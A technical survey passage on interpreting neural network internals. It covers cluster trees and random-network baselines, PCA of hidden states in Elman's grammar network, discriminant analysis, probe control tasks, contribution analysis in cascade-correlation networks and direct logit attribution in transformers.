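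Designers can also build the classes into the output code, as in the original version of NETtalk. In *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, Verschure (1992) counted how often each of 24 articulatory features occurred in the target codes for vowels and for consonants. Only eight features occurred in both, and those were unevenly split between the two classes. "Voiced", for example, was part of the code for 21 consonants and one vowel. Of 51 sounds, only one had a code made up entirely of features typical of the opposite class. Verschure argued that the designers had put the distinction into the targets and then mistaken it for something the network had discovered.

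That is a fair criticism of the original analysis, since a network that must switch on different output units for vowels and consonants is bound to separate them somewhere. But the output units can't fully explain the separation, because it also appeared in Rosenberg's version, which had no articulatory features.

### What training adds

Kolen thought that training mostly adjusted how the network's states were mapped to outputs. He argued that because the states form clusters even without training, one can always construct an output function for a random network that gives each cluster the right label. Engineers later used a version of this idea in echo state networks, which keep their random recurrent weights and learn only the output weights.

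But an SRN cannot attach labels freely. Each output unit takes one weighted sum, so it can only divide the states with a single flat boundary. In the one-unit example, the states for "ab" and "ba" are the two middle intervals, so no single threshold can turn an output unit on for them and off for "aa" and "bb" at the ends. The network would have to rearrange its states to do this. Kolen acknowledged that the prediction task forces the network to arrange its clusters to suit a single output layer.

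The trees that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues drew during training show the clusters being rearranged. They had noticed clusters in an untrained network six years before Kolen's paper. The states for each letter were already subdivided by the letters before it, and they explained that the context units encode the path without any error correction. The distances were small, at most about 0.6, because the initial weights were small.

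At first, training almost erased this information. After 100 passes, the network's output for another S was 0.36 after the first S in the grammar and 0.37 after the second, and its output for X was 0.33 after both. The weights from the letters were still changing, so the copied context meant something different on each pass, and the corrections to the context weights cancelled out. Once each letter had a stable code, the network could learn to use the context, and by about 700 passes the distances between states had more than doubled. The path information in the finished network therefore came at least partly from training.

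The order of the branches also distinguishes trained from untrained networks. A contraction groups strings by their latest letter first. In Kolen's tree, strings ending in TS, SS and XS are neighbours, although the first two endings lead to node 1 and the third to node 5. Strings ending in VV also lead to node 5, but they are in another part of the tree. In the trained three-unit network, all the node 5 states were together. The random network had kept states for different nodes apart, but only training grouped the states by node. This grouping was less thorough in the 15-unit network, where the splits by previous move may well have appeared without training.

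Tiňo and colleagues tested how well clusters in untrained networks could predict the next symbol in a sequence. They fed a sequence to networks with 16 hidden units, sorted the hidden states into as many as 300 clusters, and counted which symbol followed each cluster. They used these counts to make predictions, without changing any network weights. The score was the average surprise per symbol, where 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means guessing evenly among the four symbols. For comparison, they used a variable-length Markov model, a statistical model that predicts from the last few symbols and includes earlier ones only where they improve the prediction.

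| Sequence | Markov model | Clusters from untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the activity of a chaotic laser | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Artificial language with nested strings | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, the untrained clusters did nearly as well as full training. The artificial language was harder because the second half of each string mirrors the first, as in 1243, where 4 matches 2 and 3 matches 1. A predictor that uses only recent symbols therefore fails on long strings. Measured against the best possible score of 0.477, training removed about four-fifths of the avoidable error left by the untrained clusters.

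The clusters in an untrained network are meaningful because they group input histories that often have similar continuations. But because they appear without training, finding such clusters in a trained network is weak evidence of what it learned. Tiňo and colleagues recommended comparing every trained recurrent network with Markov models and with clusters from the same network before training.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

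Interpretability researchers have recently run much the same test on SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They present the comparison with random weights as a standard sanity check and cite earlier work on image classifiers for it, not Kolen or Tiňo. For each model they compared five versions:

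- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at its starting weights, before any training;
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained input and output word vectors kept;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a word or word fragment occurred.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 of the learned directions, called latents, from each SAE. A language model read the passages that activated each latent most strongly and wrote an explanation, such as "nouns related to economic development". It then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in other passages had activated the latent. Heap and colleagues counted the latent as interpretable if these judgements were accurate.

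In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A researcher could not have told from a large model's average score alone whether it had learned anything.

The control suggests the reason. A word still enters a random transformer as the same vector each time, just as every token of "dog" shared one column of weights in Elman's network. An SAE can find that vector, and an explanation such as "the word 'trainers'" is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different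 words and still had accurate explanations. The paper's criticism is limited to the average score, which can't detect whether an SAE has found something that training put there.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. In one baseline they froze the decoder at random values, and in another the encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, decoder directions could move, but only while their cosine with their random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.) Their main comparisons, on the Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B models, came out close:

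| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from individual latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder therefore has a great deal of room to learn, and the fully frozen versions are a fairer test. They did clearly worse on some measures, with reconstruction falling to about 0.6 and scores for changing facts falling from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.63.

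Concept detection was the exception. At one setting, an SAE with a completely random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since the SAE for Gemma had 73,728 and some of them will match almost any concept by chance.

They also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of these directions, and some directions occurred far more often than others. Four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent.

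## Principal components and discriminant projections of hidden states

A cluster tree shows which hidden states are close together, but not the direction in which two groups differ or the path a network takes from one state to the next. Principal component analysis (PCA) can show both. Researchers who use it treat directions in the hidden space as the parts of a network, and look first at those along which the states vary most.

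### Finding the components

PCA of a trained network takes five steps:

1. Record the hidden states h of the frozen network, as for cluster analysis.
2. Compute the mean state m and subtract it from every state.
3. Build the covariance matrix S. Its entry for units i and j is the average of (hᵢ − mᵢ)(hⱼ − mⱼ), which is positive if the two units tend to rise together and negative if one rises as the other falls. The entries on the diagonal are the variances of the single units.
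4. Find the eigenvectors of S. These are the directions v that S stretches or shrinks without turning, so that S v = λv. The number λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the states along v.
5. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The position of a state on a component is v · (h − m).

The components are at right angles to one another, and their eigenvalues add up to the total variance. Keeping all of them loses nothing, because they are only a rotation of the original axes. There are never more components than hidden units, so a network that encodes more properties than it has units can't have a separate component for each. (SAEs avoid this limit by learning more directions than there are units.)

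The four states used earlier to build a cluster tree, (0.9, 0.2) for "dog", (0.8, 0.3) for "cat", (0.2, 0.8) for "see" and (0.1, 0.9) for "chase", have a mean of (0.5, 0.55) and this covariance matrix:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1** | 0.1250 | −0.1075 |
| **Unit 2** | −0.1075 | 0.0925 |

The first component, (0.76, −0.65), accounts for 99.99 per cent of the variance and puts the nouns at 0.53 and 0.39 and the verbs at −0.39 and −0.53. The second, (0.65, 0.76), accounts for the remaining 0.01 per cent, and most researchers would drop it. But the output unit in that example, which paired "dog" with "see" and "cat" with "chase", had weights of 600 and 700, which point almost exactly along the second component. An eigenvalue measures how much the states vary in a direction, but the rest of the network may depend on a direction in which they hardly vary.

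### Elman's relative clauses

The best-known use of PCA on a connectionist network is in Elman's (1991) *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*. His word-prediction experiment a year earlier had recovered word classes, but a word's grammatical role can change while its class stays the same. "Window" is always a noun, but it is the subject of "the window broke" and the object of "the boy broke the window". Critics of connectionism, notably Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, doubted that networks could represent this kind of structure.

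Elman generated sentences from a small grammar:

- A sentence is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop.
- A noun phrase is a name, a noun, or a noun with a relative clause.
- A verb phrase is a verb, with or without an object.
- A relative clause is "who" followed by a subject and verb ("who boys chase") or by a verb phrase ("who chases boys").

A noun inside a relative clause could have its own relative clause, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number. "Chase" and "feed" required an object, "see" and "hear" could take one, and "walk" and "live" could not. Relative clauses complicated both rules. In "dog who cat chases sees girl", no noun follows "chases" because "dog" is already its object, and "sees" has to agree with "dog" rather than the nearer noun, "cat".

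The network was an SRN with 70 hidden units and a separate input unit for each word. In pilot runs it had failed to learn from the full mixture of sentences, so Elman introduced relative clauses gradually. Each phase used 10,000 sentences and five passes through them:

| Phase | Sentences with relative clauses | Mean length, with full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.46 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.92 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.38 |
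| 4 | 75% | 6.02 |

A later paper, *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, reports evidence that recurrent networks do not need simplified input at the start. Whether or not Elman's network needed such input, it learned the task. On new sentences, the average cosine between its outputs and the true probabilities of the next word was 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a main verb that agreed with "boys" rather than an object for "chases".

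To see how the network did this, he ran PCA on the hidden states, then plotted the state after each word of a few test sentences. Joining the points shows the network's trajectory through the hidden space as it processes each sentence. For each grammatical property, he looked for components on which the trajectories differed.

The hidden states for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" differed along component 2 according to the number of the main subject. They separated at the first word, stayed apart through the identical relative clause, and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters.

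Elman plotted the hidden states for "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy" on principal components 1 and 3. The three verbs occupied different positions according to whether they take an object. Subject and object nouns were in different regions, so the same word had a different state in each role. Component 4 separated nouns from verbs regardless of role.

On components 1 and 11, "boy chases boy" traced a path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause traced roughly the same path, but shifted to the left and slightly downwards, closer to the noun it modified. A clause inside a clause was shifted further, so the position of the path encoded how deeply the current clause was embedded. This code degraded after about three levels. The degradation did more harm to sentences with a clause in the middle, where the network has to return to an earlier subject, than to sentences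 with clauses at the end, such as "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy".

The result for component 2 is good evidence of learning. In an untrained network whose rules are contractions, the difference between "boy" and "boys" would shrink with each later word. In the trained network, it lasted as long as the task required and then disappeared. The shifted copies are weaker evidence, because an untrained network also gives the same word different states in different contexts. Elman noted that the network kept successive clauses apart in "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy" although the task didn't require it. He did not report the same plots for the network before training.

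### Component 11 and choosing by eye

Elman examined trajectories along various principal components and reported those that showed a grammatical distinction, regardless of their rank. The 70 components give 2,415 possible pairs to plot, some of which could look orderly for three or four sentences by chance. However, he reported that the pattern for relative clauses held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A stricter test would have been to fix the choice of component 11 and then measure how well it predicted embedding depth in new sentences. Another would have been to remove that component and check whether agreement failed only in embedded clauses.

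Depth lay as far down the list as component 11, so anyone who had plotted only the first two or three components, as is usual, would have missed it and might have concluded that the network did not represent depth at all. PCA does not use information about grammar, so there is no general reason for a grammatical property to line up with a single component. When two components have nearly equal eigenvalues, even their directions are close to arbitrary, and a slightly different sample of sentences can rotate one into the other.

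These components also do not each have a single function. Component 1, for example, appears in the plots for both verb type and depth. Elman warned that PCA is linear, whereas the next layer may combine components nonlinearly, so the plots may give an incomplete picture of the computation. His interpretation relied less on the axes than on how the network moves between states. He compared the network to a combination lock, in which each number moves the mechanism to a new state and its effect depends on the numbers before it. On this view, words are cues that move the network between grammatical states. This account describes what the network does over time but does not identify which weights produce each movement.

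### Variance spread thinly or piled up

For the reading network with 300 hidden units, Bullinaria found that the first three principal components accounted for 9.6, 7.8 and 6.7 per cent of the variance, or 24 per cent together. Two components were enough to separate the average states for vowels, consonants and silent letters. Among individual words, "give" and the "-ind" family were in the wrong groups, as they had been in the cluster tree. Retraining with 30 units raised the three shares only to 17.4, 11.7 and 8.6 per cent.

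He also tried multidimensional scaling, which moves points on a page until the order of the distances between them matches the original order as closely as possible. For the averages, the rank correlation with the original distances was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two components. The exception words were still misplaced, but they tended to be nearer the edges of their clusters.

Current language models often have the opposite problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a few enormous activations caused the first component to hold between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. This can make a poor description look nearly perfect. Their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance, but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component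 unexplained.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, measured how well the language model GPT-2 predicts text after losing the smaller components of its activations. The intact model had a perplexity of 47, where lower is better. Reducing the activations in six of its layers to the top 8 components kept about 95 per cent of the variance but raised perplexity to 3,441. With 256 components and 99.9 per cent of the variance, perplexity was still 145. The model therefore needs directions with little variance. The test never removed the largest components, so it doesn't show that they are unimportant. Much of the 95 per cent probably comes from the massive activations that Delisle and Tan describe.

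Counting components can be misleading for the same reason. Elman suggested that the eigenvalues could show how many hidden units a task requires, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counts the components needed to explain a set share of the variance, such as 95 per cent. The count fairly summarises where the activity lies, but the remaining 5 per cent may contain something the network needs.

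### Easy features and hard ones

These comparisons leave open whether the large components carry the more important information. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training networks on features that mattered equally to the output. In their simplest experiment, a layered network with 32 binary inputs learned two tasks, each with its own output unit. The easy task was to detect whether one particular input was on, and the hard task was to detect whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The trained network performed both tasks perfectly on new inputs.

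The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent and the hard one for about 5 per cent. On the first two principal components, the states formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but could only guess at the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature. Training on additional easy features moved the hard one to even lower-ranked components.

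The network used both features. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states for inputs with and without a feature, then added a multiple of it to each hidden state or subtracted it. This could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its other answer. The hard feature needed a smaller change because the hidden states for its two values were closer together.

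The experiments pointed to two main reasons why easy features take up more variance than hard ones. The first is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The second is that a hard feature can be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Rare features also take up less variance than common ones. Some of the easy feature's advantage was present before training, when a linear classifier could already read that feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

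The bias does not always favour the easy feature. Shape accounted for more variance than colour in some image networks, although they learned colour first. But the bias could still explain component 11. Elman's network learned simple sentences before it was trained on any relative clauses, and deep embedding was always rarer than a plain subject and verb. One would therefore expect its code for depth to have low variance, even if its predictions relied heavily on that code.

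Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study strong signals because they are easy to find. Intervening on a component can confirm that the network uses it, but researchers usually choose the components using tools such as PCA, so the interventions cannot reveal features that those tools missed. SAEs may have the same bias, because they are trained to reduce squared error, and the features with the most variance contribute the most error. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, most SAEs recovered almost nothing but the most frequent directions, which is consistent with this bias.

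### Discriminant analysis and random groups

Discriminant analysis can find an important direction even when it has little variance. The researcher supplies groups, such as words with a long "i" and words with a short "i", and the analysis finds the direction that best separates them. Bullinaria credits Wiles and Ollila (1992), in *Intersecting regions*, with using it successfully on networks that had to bind the features of a visual scene.

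The method splits the covariance matrix into two parts, S = W + B. W measures the spread of the states around the mean of their own group, and B measures the spread of the group means around the overall mean. With two groups, the best direction v is the one that maximizes

(v · B v) / (v · S v)

This ratio, B/S, is 0 if the two means coincide along v and 1 if all the states in each group fall on the same point.

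For 160 words from the reading network, Bullinaria obtained a B/S of 1.0000, an apparently perfect separation of long from short vowels. He obtained the same value when he assigned the same words to two groups at random.

This happens because a direction in a space of 300 units has 300 adjustable numbers, and placing 160 words on two chosen points imposes only 160 conditions, so a solution almost always exists, whatever the labels. He therefore repeated the test with all 511 relevant words in the training data, and B/S was 0.98 for the true groups and 0.61 for random ones. The figure for random groups is close to the 0.59 expected by chance. For two groups, B/S equals the share of the variation in the labels that a linear regression on the activations can account for. With random labels, that share averages the number of units divided by one less than the number of words, or 300/510.

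The true groups had a B/S of 0.98, far above chance, but the direction failed to classify new words that the network pronounced correctly. Bullinaria then generated 14,766 words and non-words. B/S fell to 0.83, and the groups overlapped by thousands of items, with exception words such as "give" and "pint" among the worst. The method favours tight groups, whereas correct pronunciation only requires each word to be on the correct side. Once an output unit is nearly fully on or off, large differences in its total input hardly change its activation, so training does not push the groups to become compact.

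Next, he adjusted the direction step by step until every word was on the correct side. This worked, but the same procedure could also separate random groups, although presumably in a much smaller set of words. A flat boundary in N dimensions can usually separate randomly labelled points if there are fewer than about 2N of them, and almost never if there are many more. The limit is about 600 points for 300 units, so 511 words are too few to rule out a meaningless boundary. The limit is about 60 points for 30 units, and he could indeed no longer separate random groups in the 30-unit network.

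Researchers can repeat the analysis with random labels to test whether it could separate arbitrary groups, or on the untrained network to test whether the grouping came from training. *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999) compared the trained network with the untrained one, using discriminant analyses of the hidden states.

### Control tasks for probes

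A linear probe is close to a discriminant analysis, since it too uses labelled examples to find a direction that separates classes. The same worry came up again two decades later. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from its activations, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. They called the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity:

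| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gains 0.1 points on the real task, but it can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organizes words by part of speech.

Bullinaria's test differed slightly from this one. His random labels had no pattern, so a direction that fitted them could not have worked for new words. Hewitt and Liang's random tags do carry over to new sentences, because the words recur, and a probe can succeed by memorizing each word's tag. Testing on new examples, which is now routine, would expose the false separation in the reading network but not this kind of memorization. Bullinaria's control is closer to the one in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which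 shuffles the training labels and leaves the test labels alone. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on a task with nested brackets reached 100 per cent accuracy with true labels. With shuffled labels they stayed at about 24 per cent, no better than a guess based on position in the string.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word one fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity of real language, so a simple look-up table could solve them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the model had random weights, so it also depends on the activations. Selectivity may therefore partly measure how easy it is to recognize a word from the activations. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this. Probes on ELMo's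 first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Control tasks are still used, for example in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which applies them to linear and nonlinear probes.

### Directions that the network uses

Even a selective probe finds only a direction that could separate the classes. In the reading network, Bullinaria could compare such directions with the ones the network actually used, because each phoneme had its own output unit, whose weights set a direction in the hidden space. For the long and short "i", the relevant direction is the difference between the weights of two output units. These are its angles to the directions he had found by analysis:

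| Network | Discriminant analysis | After step-by-step adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hidden units | 113° | 63° |
| 30 hidden units | 24° | 3° |

With 300 units, a direction that put all the words on the correct side was still 63 degrees away from the one the network used. With 30 units, few other directions could separate the words, and the adjusted direction almost exactly matched the network's. A direction that separates the classes is therefore much better evidence of the network's method when there are few spare units.

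Plotting the words along the output weights finally put "give" and "pint" on the correct sides of the boundary. The words closest to it were exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations such as "wind". Scaling down all the weights to simulate brain damage moved the words roughly in parallel, so these borderline words crossed it first, and the network began to pronounce exceptions as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder, make the same kind of error.

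Bullinaria acknowledged that output weights are much harder to use when the output code is more complicated. These weights also apply directly only to the last hidden layer, because the effect of an earlier layer depends on all the layers and weights between it and the output.

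## Contribution analysis by activations and output weights

The total input to an output unit is a sum with one term for each unit that feeds it. Bullinaria's plots along the output weights show only the total. Contribution analysis keeps the terms separate and treats them as the parts of the network.

### Activation times weight

A hidden unit's effect on an output unit depends on both its activation and the weight between them. If hidden unit A has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 to the output unit, it adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the output unit's total input. If hidden unit B has an activation of 0.2 and a weight of 3, it adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, nearly seven times as much, even though A is more active. If another input lowers B's activation to 0.01, B adds only 0.03, a third of what A adds, although its weight is still thirty times as large.

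Sanger (1989) proposed studying these products in *Contribution Analysis*. As Shultz and Elman describe his method, a contribution has three factors:

c = w · a · (2t − 1)

Here a is the activation of the sending unit, w is its weight to the output unit, and t is the output unit's target, 0 or 1. The last factor is +1 for a target of 1 and −1 for a target of 0, so a positive contribution pushes the output towards its target. In the example, B contributes +0.6 if the target is 1. If the target is 0, it contributes −0.6 because it pushes the output away from 0.

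Each combination of output unit, hidden unit and input pattern has one contribution. Sanger put the contributions in a three-dimensional array, cut it into two-dimensional slices and ran PCA on each slice. A slice for one output unit has a column for each hidden unit, and shows how the contributions to that output are divided among the hidden units. A slice for one hidden unit has a column for each output unit, and shows which outputs the hidden unit raises or lowers. Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English text.

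### Cross-connections

Analyses of hidden activations work best when everything that reaches the output passes through one hidden layer. Cross-connections, which skip one or more layers, break this condition. The trained XOR network of Rumelhart and colleagues had cross-connections, and no one could have worked out what those connections did by examining the hidden unit alone.

Cascade-correlation, a training algorithm by Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere, creates cross-connections throughout a network. It starts with the input units connected directly to the output units and adds hidden units one at a time, choosing each for how well its activations correlate with the remaining error. Each new unit forms its own layer. It receives connections from all the input units and all earlier hidden units, and connects to the output units.

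Shultz and Elman adapted contribution analysis to these networks by including the contributions of input units as well as hidden ones. They also replaced Sanger's array with a flat table with a row for each input pattern and a column for each weight into an output unit.

One of their tasks shows why the direct connections matter. Three networks had to classify the sum of two numbers as greater than, less than or equal to a third. The hidden unit in these networks mainly distinguished equal from unequal answers. The output units already sum their inputs, so the hidden unit did not have to do the addition. An analysis of the hidden unit alone would have missed the direct connections, which performed most of the comparison.

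### Three ways to prepare the table

Shultz and Elman multiplied each contribution by the sign of its target, as Sanger had, and ran PCA on the correlations between the columns. They then used varimax rotation, which turns the main components so that each contribution is strongly associated with only a few of them. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the target sign. Finally, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, also replaced the correlations with covariances. They compared the three versions on three tasks, training three networks on each:

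- **Continuous XOR.** The inputs x and y each run from 0.1 to 1.0, and the output should be positive if exactly one of them is above 0.55. The networks needed five or six hidden units.
- **Arithmetic comparison.** The network adds or multiplies two whole numbers from 0 to 9, depending on a further input, and compares the result with another number. This took seven or eight hidden units.
- **Two spirals.** Two interlocking spirals wrap three times around a centre, with 97 points on each, and the network must decide which spiral a point is on. This took 12 to 16 hidden units.

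The percentages below are shares of the variance in the first network for each task. The other two networks gave similar results.

| Version | Continuous XOR | Arithmetic comparison | Two spirals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target sign, correlations | Four clusters, one for each combination of high and low inputs, but no clear role for either component | Three components (30.2%, 21.9%, 20.2%) jointly separate answers and operations | Spirals not separated |
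| No target sign, correlations | First two components follow x and y; the third gives the answer | Largest components follow the inputs; "equal" answers not isolated | Spirals not separated |
| No target sign, covariances | Answer (44.3%), x (26.1%), y (25.6%) | Greater or less (51.1%), operation (20.2%), the two numbers (10.6%, 7.0%) | x (40.7%), spirals (20.7% and 9.8% together), y (6.4%) |

On the two-spirals problem, a diagonal line in the plane of the second and fourth components of the covariance version separated the spirals except for 11 points of each. The network classified all 194 points correctly, so the other components must have helped it classify the remaining 22.

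Multiplying contributions by the target's sign hid the difference between the two spirals because they are symmetric. For every point (x, y) on one spiral, the point (−x, −y) is on the other. Suppose a unit contributes 0.8 at (x, y), where the target is positive. At (−x, −y), it contributes −0.8 and the target is negative, so multiplying by the target's sign gives 0.8 at both points and makes them look identical.

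The problem also affects tasks that are not symmetrical. If a network makes no errors, the signed contributions to an output unit, including the bias, have a positive sum for every input, so the sign of the sum no longer shows which answer the network gave. Shultz and Elman saw that the scaling obscured the solution and suggested leaving it out. They also pointed out that the network has access to targets only during training. However, unsigned contributions do not show whether a unit helps or hinders the correct answer.

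Bullinaria instead used the sign of the output unit's total input. When the network is right, this gives the same result as Sanger's definition. When the network is wrong, the units that caused the error receive positive contributions, because they pushed the output in the direction it went. This version would therefore also have hidden the spirals.

A separate problem is that correlations discard the size of the output weights, which covariances keep. Computing correlations standardizes each column by dividing it by its standard deviation. Without the target sign, the contributions of a unit with weight w are w · a, and their standard deviation is |w| times that of the activations, so the division cancels everything about the weight except its sign. If the activations of units A and B vary equally, for example, B's contributions have 30² = 900 times the variance of A's, but the two variances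 are equal after standardizing. PCA on these correlations is therefore little more than PCA on standardized activations, which contribution analysis was supposed to improve on.

This argument for covariances is stronger than the one from the tidiness of the resulting components, because the researchers knew the tasks and could recognize a tidy answer. The evidence on the two spirals is also incomplete. Shultz and colleagues explain in a footnote that the earlier paper left out its results on that task because they were not very clear.

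The components are less surprising than they look. Shultz and colleagues concluded that the XOR network had come to represent x and y without being trained to do so. But before a cascade-correlation network has any hidden units, only the inputs' contributions vary, so the same analysis would find x and y at the start. In the arithmetic networks, the component for the operation was strongly associated with the input unit that specified it. A component for the answer is also expected, because the contributions add up to the output unit's total input.

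Loadings measure how closely each contribution is associated with each component. In the first XOR network, hidden units 2, 3 and 4 were closely associated with the component for the answer. Both papers suggest using loadings to predict what a network would lose if a unit were removed, but leave the experiment for later.

### Predicting damage

Bullinaria used contributions to study damage directly. In his reading network, a word's position along a phoneme's output weights, including the bias, is the sum of the contributions to that phoneme's output unit. The directions for the 38 phonemes were nearly at right angles to one another (84 degrees on average). Bullinaria also used the positions to predict reading speed, assuming that an output builds up more slowly when its total input is closer to zero. He predicted that rare exception words would take longer to read aloud than rare regular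 words, but that common words would show no such difference. This broadly agreed with experiments on people.

To find out how much a network depended on single connections, he divided each contribution by the total. Suppose an output unit receives contributions of 5, −2 and −1, which add up to 2. The ratio for the first is 5/2 = 2.5. Removing it leaves −3, which reverses the answer. Removing any connection with a ratio above 1 has this effect. If a network loses N connections at once, ratios above 1/N can be enough, because the losses can add up.

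Bullinaria reported these ratios for a simpler model he had studied with Nick Chater. In the smallest networks that could learn the task, every input pattern depended on at least one contribution with a ratio above 1. In networks with more than about 150 hidden units, no pattern did. He found it worrying that a reasonably robust network needed tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units. Simulations of brain damage in small networks may therefore show only the effect of losing one crucial connection, from which researchers would learn little about the brain.

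Contributions also explain why scaling down the reading network's weights moved all the words in roughly the same direction. As the weights shrink, every hidden activation approaches 0.5 for every word. Each contribution, calculated with the original output weights, therefore approaches half its output weight, and all the words move towards the same point. That point was strongly negative for every phoneme, averaging −50.3.

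Bullinaria had tested six kinds of damage, including adding noise to the weights and removing random units. Five affected exception words and regular words differently, and all five produced errors like those of surface dyslexia. None produced anything like phonological dyslexia, in which people lose the ability to read made-up words. Contributions helped to explain the surface dyslexia pattern, but the failure to reproduce phonological dyslexia counted against the network as a complete model of reading.

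The reading network has only one hidden layer, so removing a hidden unit takes away its contribution and leaves the others unchanged. The ratio therefore predicts the effect of the removal exactly. In a cascade-correlation network, a hidden unit also feeds later hidden units, so removing it changes their contributions too. Its own contribution measures only its direct effect on the output.

### Direct logit attribution

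A similar calculation is now common for transformers. Each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) and each MLP (the small network in each layer) adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model rescales the total and multiplies it by a table of weights to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next word or word fragment. In direct logit attribution, researchers multiply each component's vector by the same weights to find how much it added to a logit. This is a contribution in the 1990s sense, with a vector in place of a single activation.

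*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents the technique as an extension of the logit lens, which converts the entire residual stream into word scores partway through the model. The paper also divides an attention head's contribution among the earlier words the head draws on. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) divides each layer's contribution among the features of a sparse autoencoder. In its worked example, the contributions add up to within 0.04 of the true difference between two logits, which is 4.31.

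Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, show how direct contributions can be both exact and incomplete. They gave language models lists of sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. With w for the difference between the two labels' output weights, including a fixed scaling for each coordinate, the margin is

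(w · e + Σ w · aᵢ + Σ w · mₗ) / ρ

where e is the vector of the current word, aᵢ is the output of attention head i, mₗ is the output of the MLP in layer l, and ρ is the rescaling factor. In Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, the calculated margin differed from the model's own by 0.045 on average.

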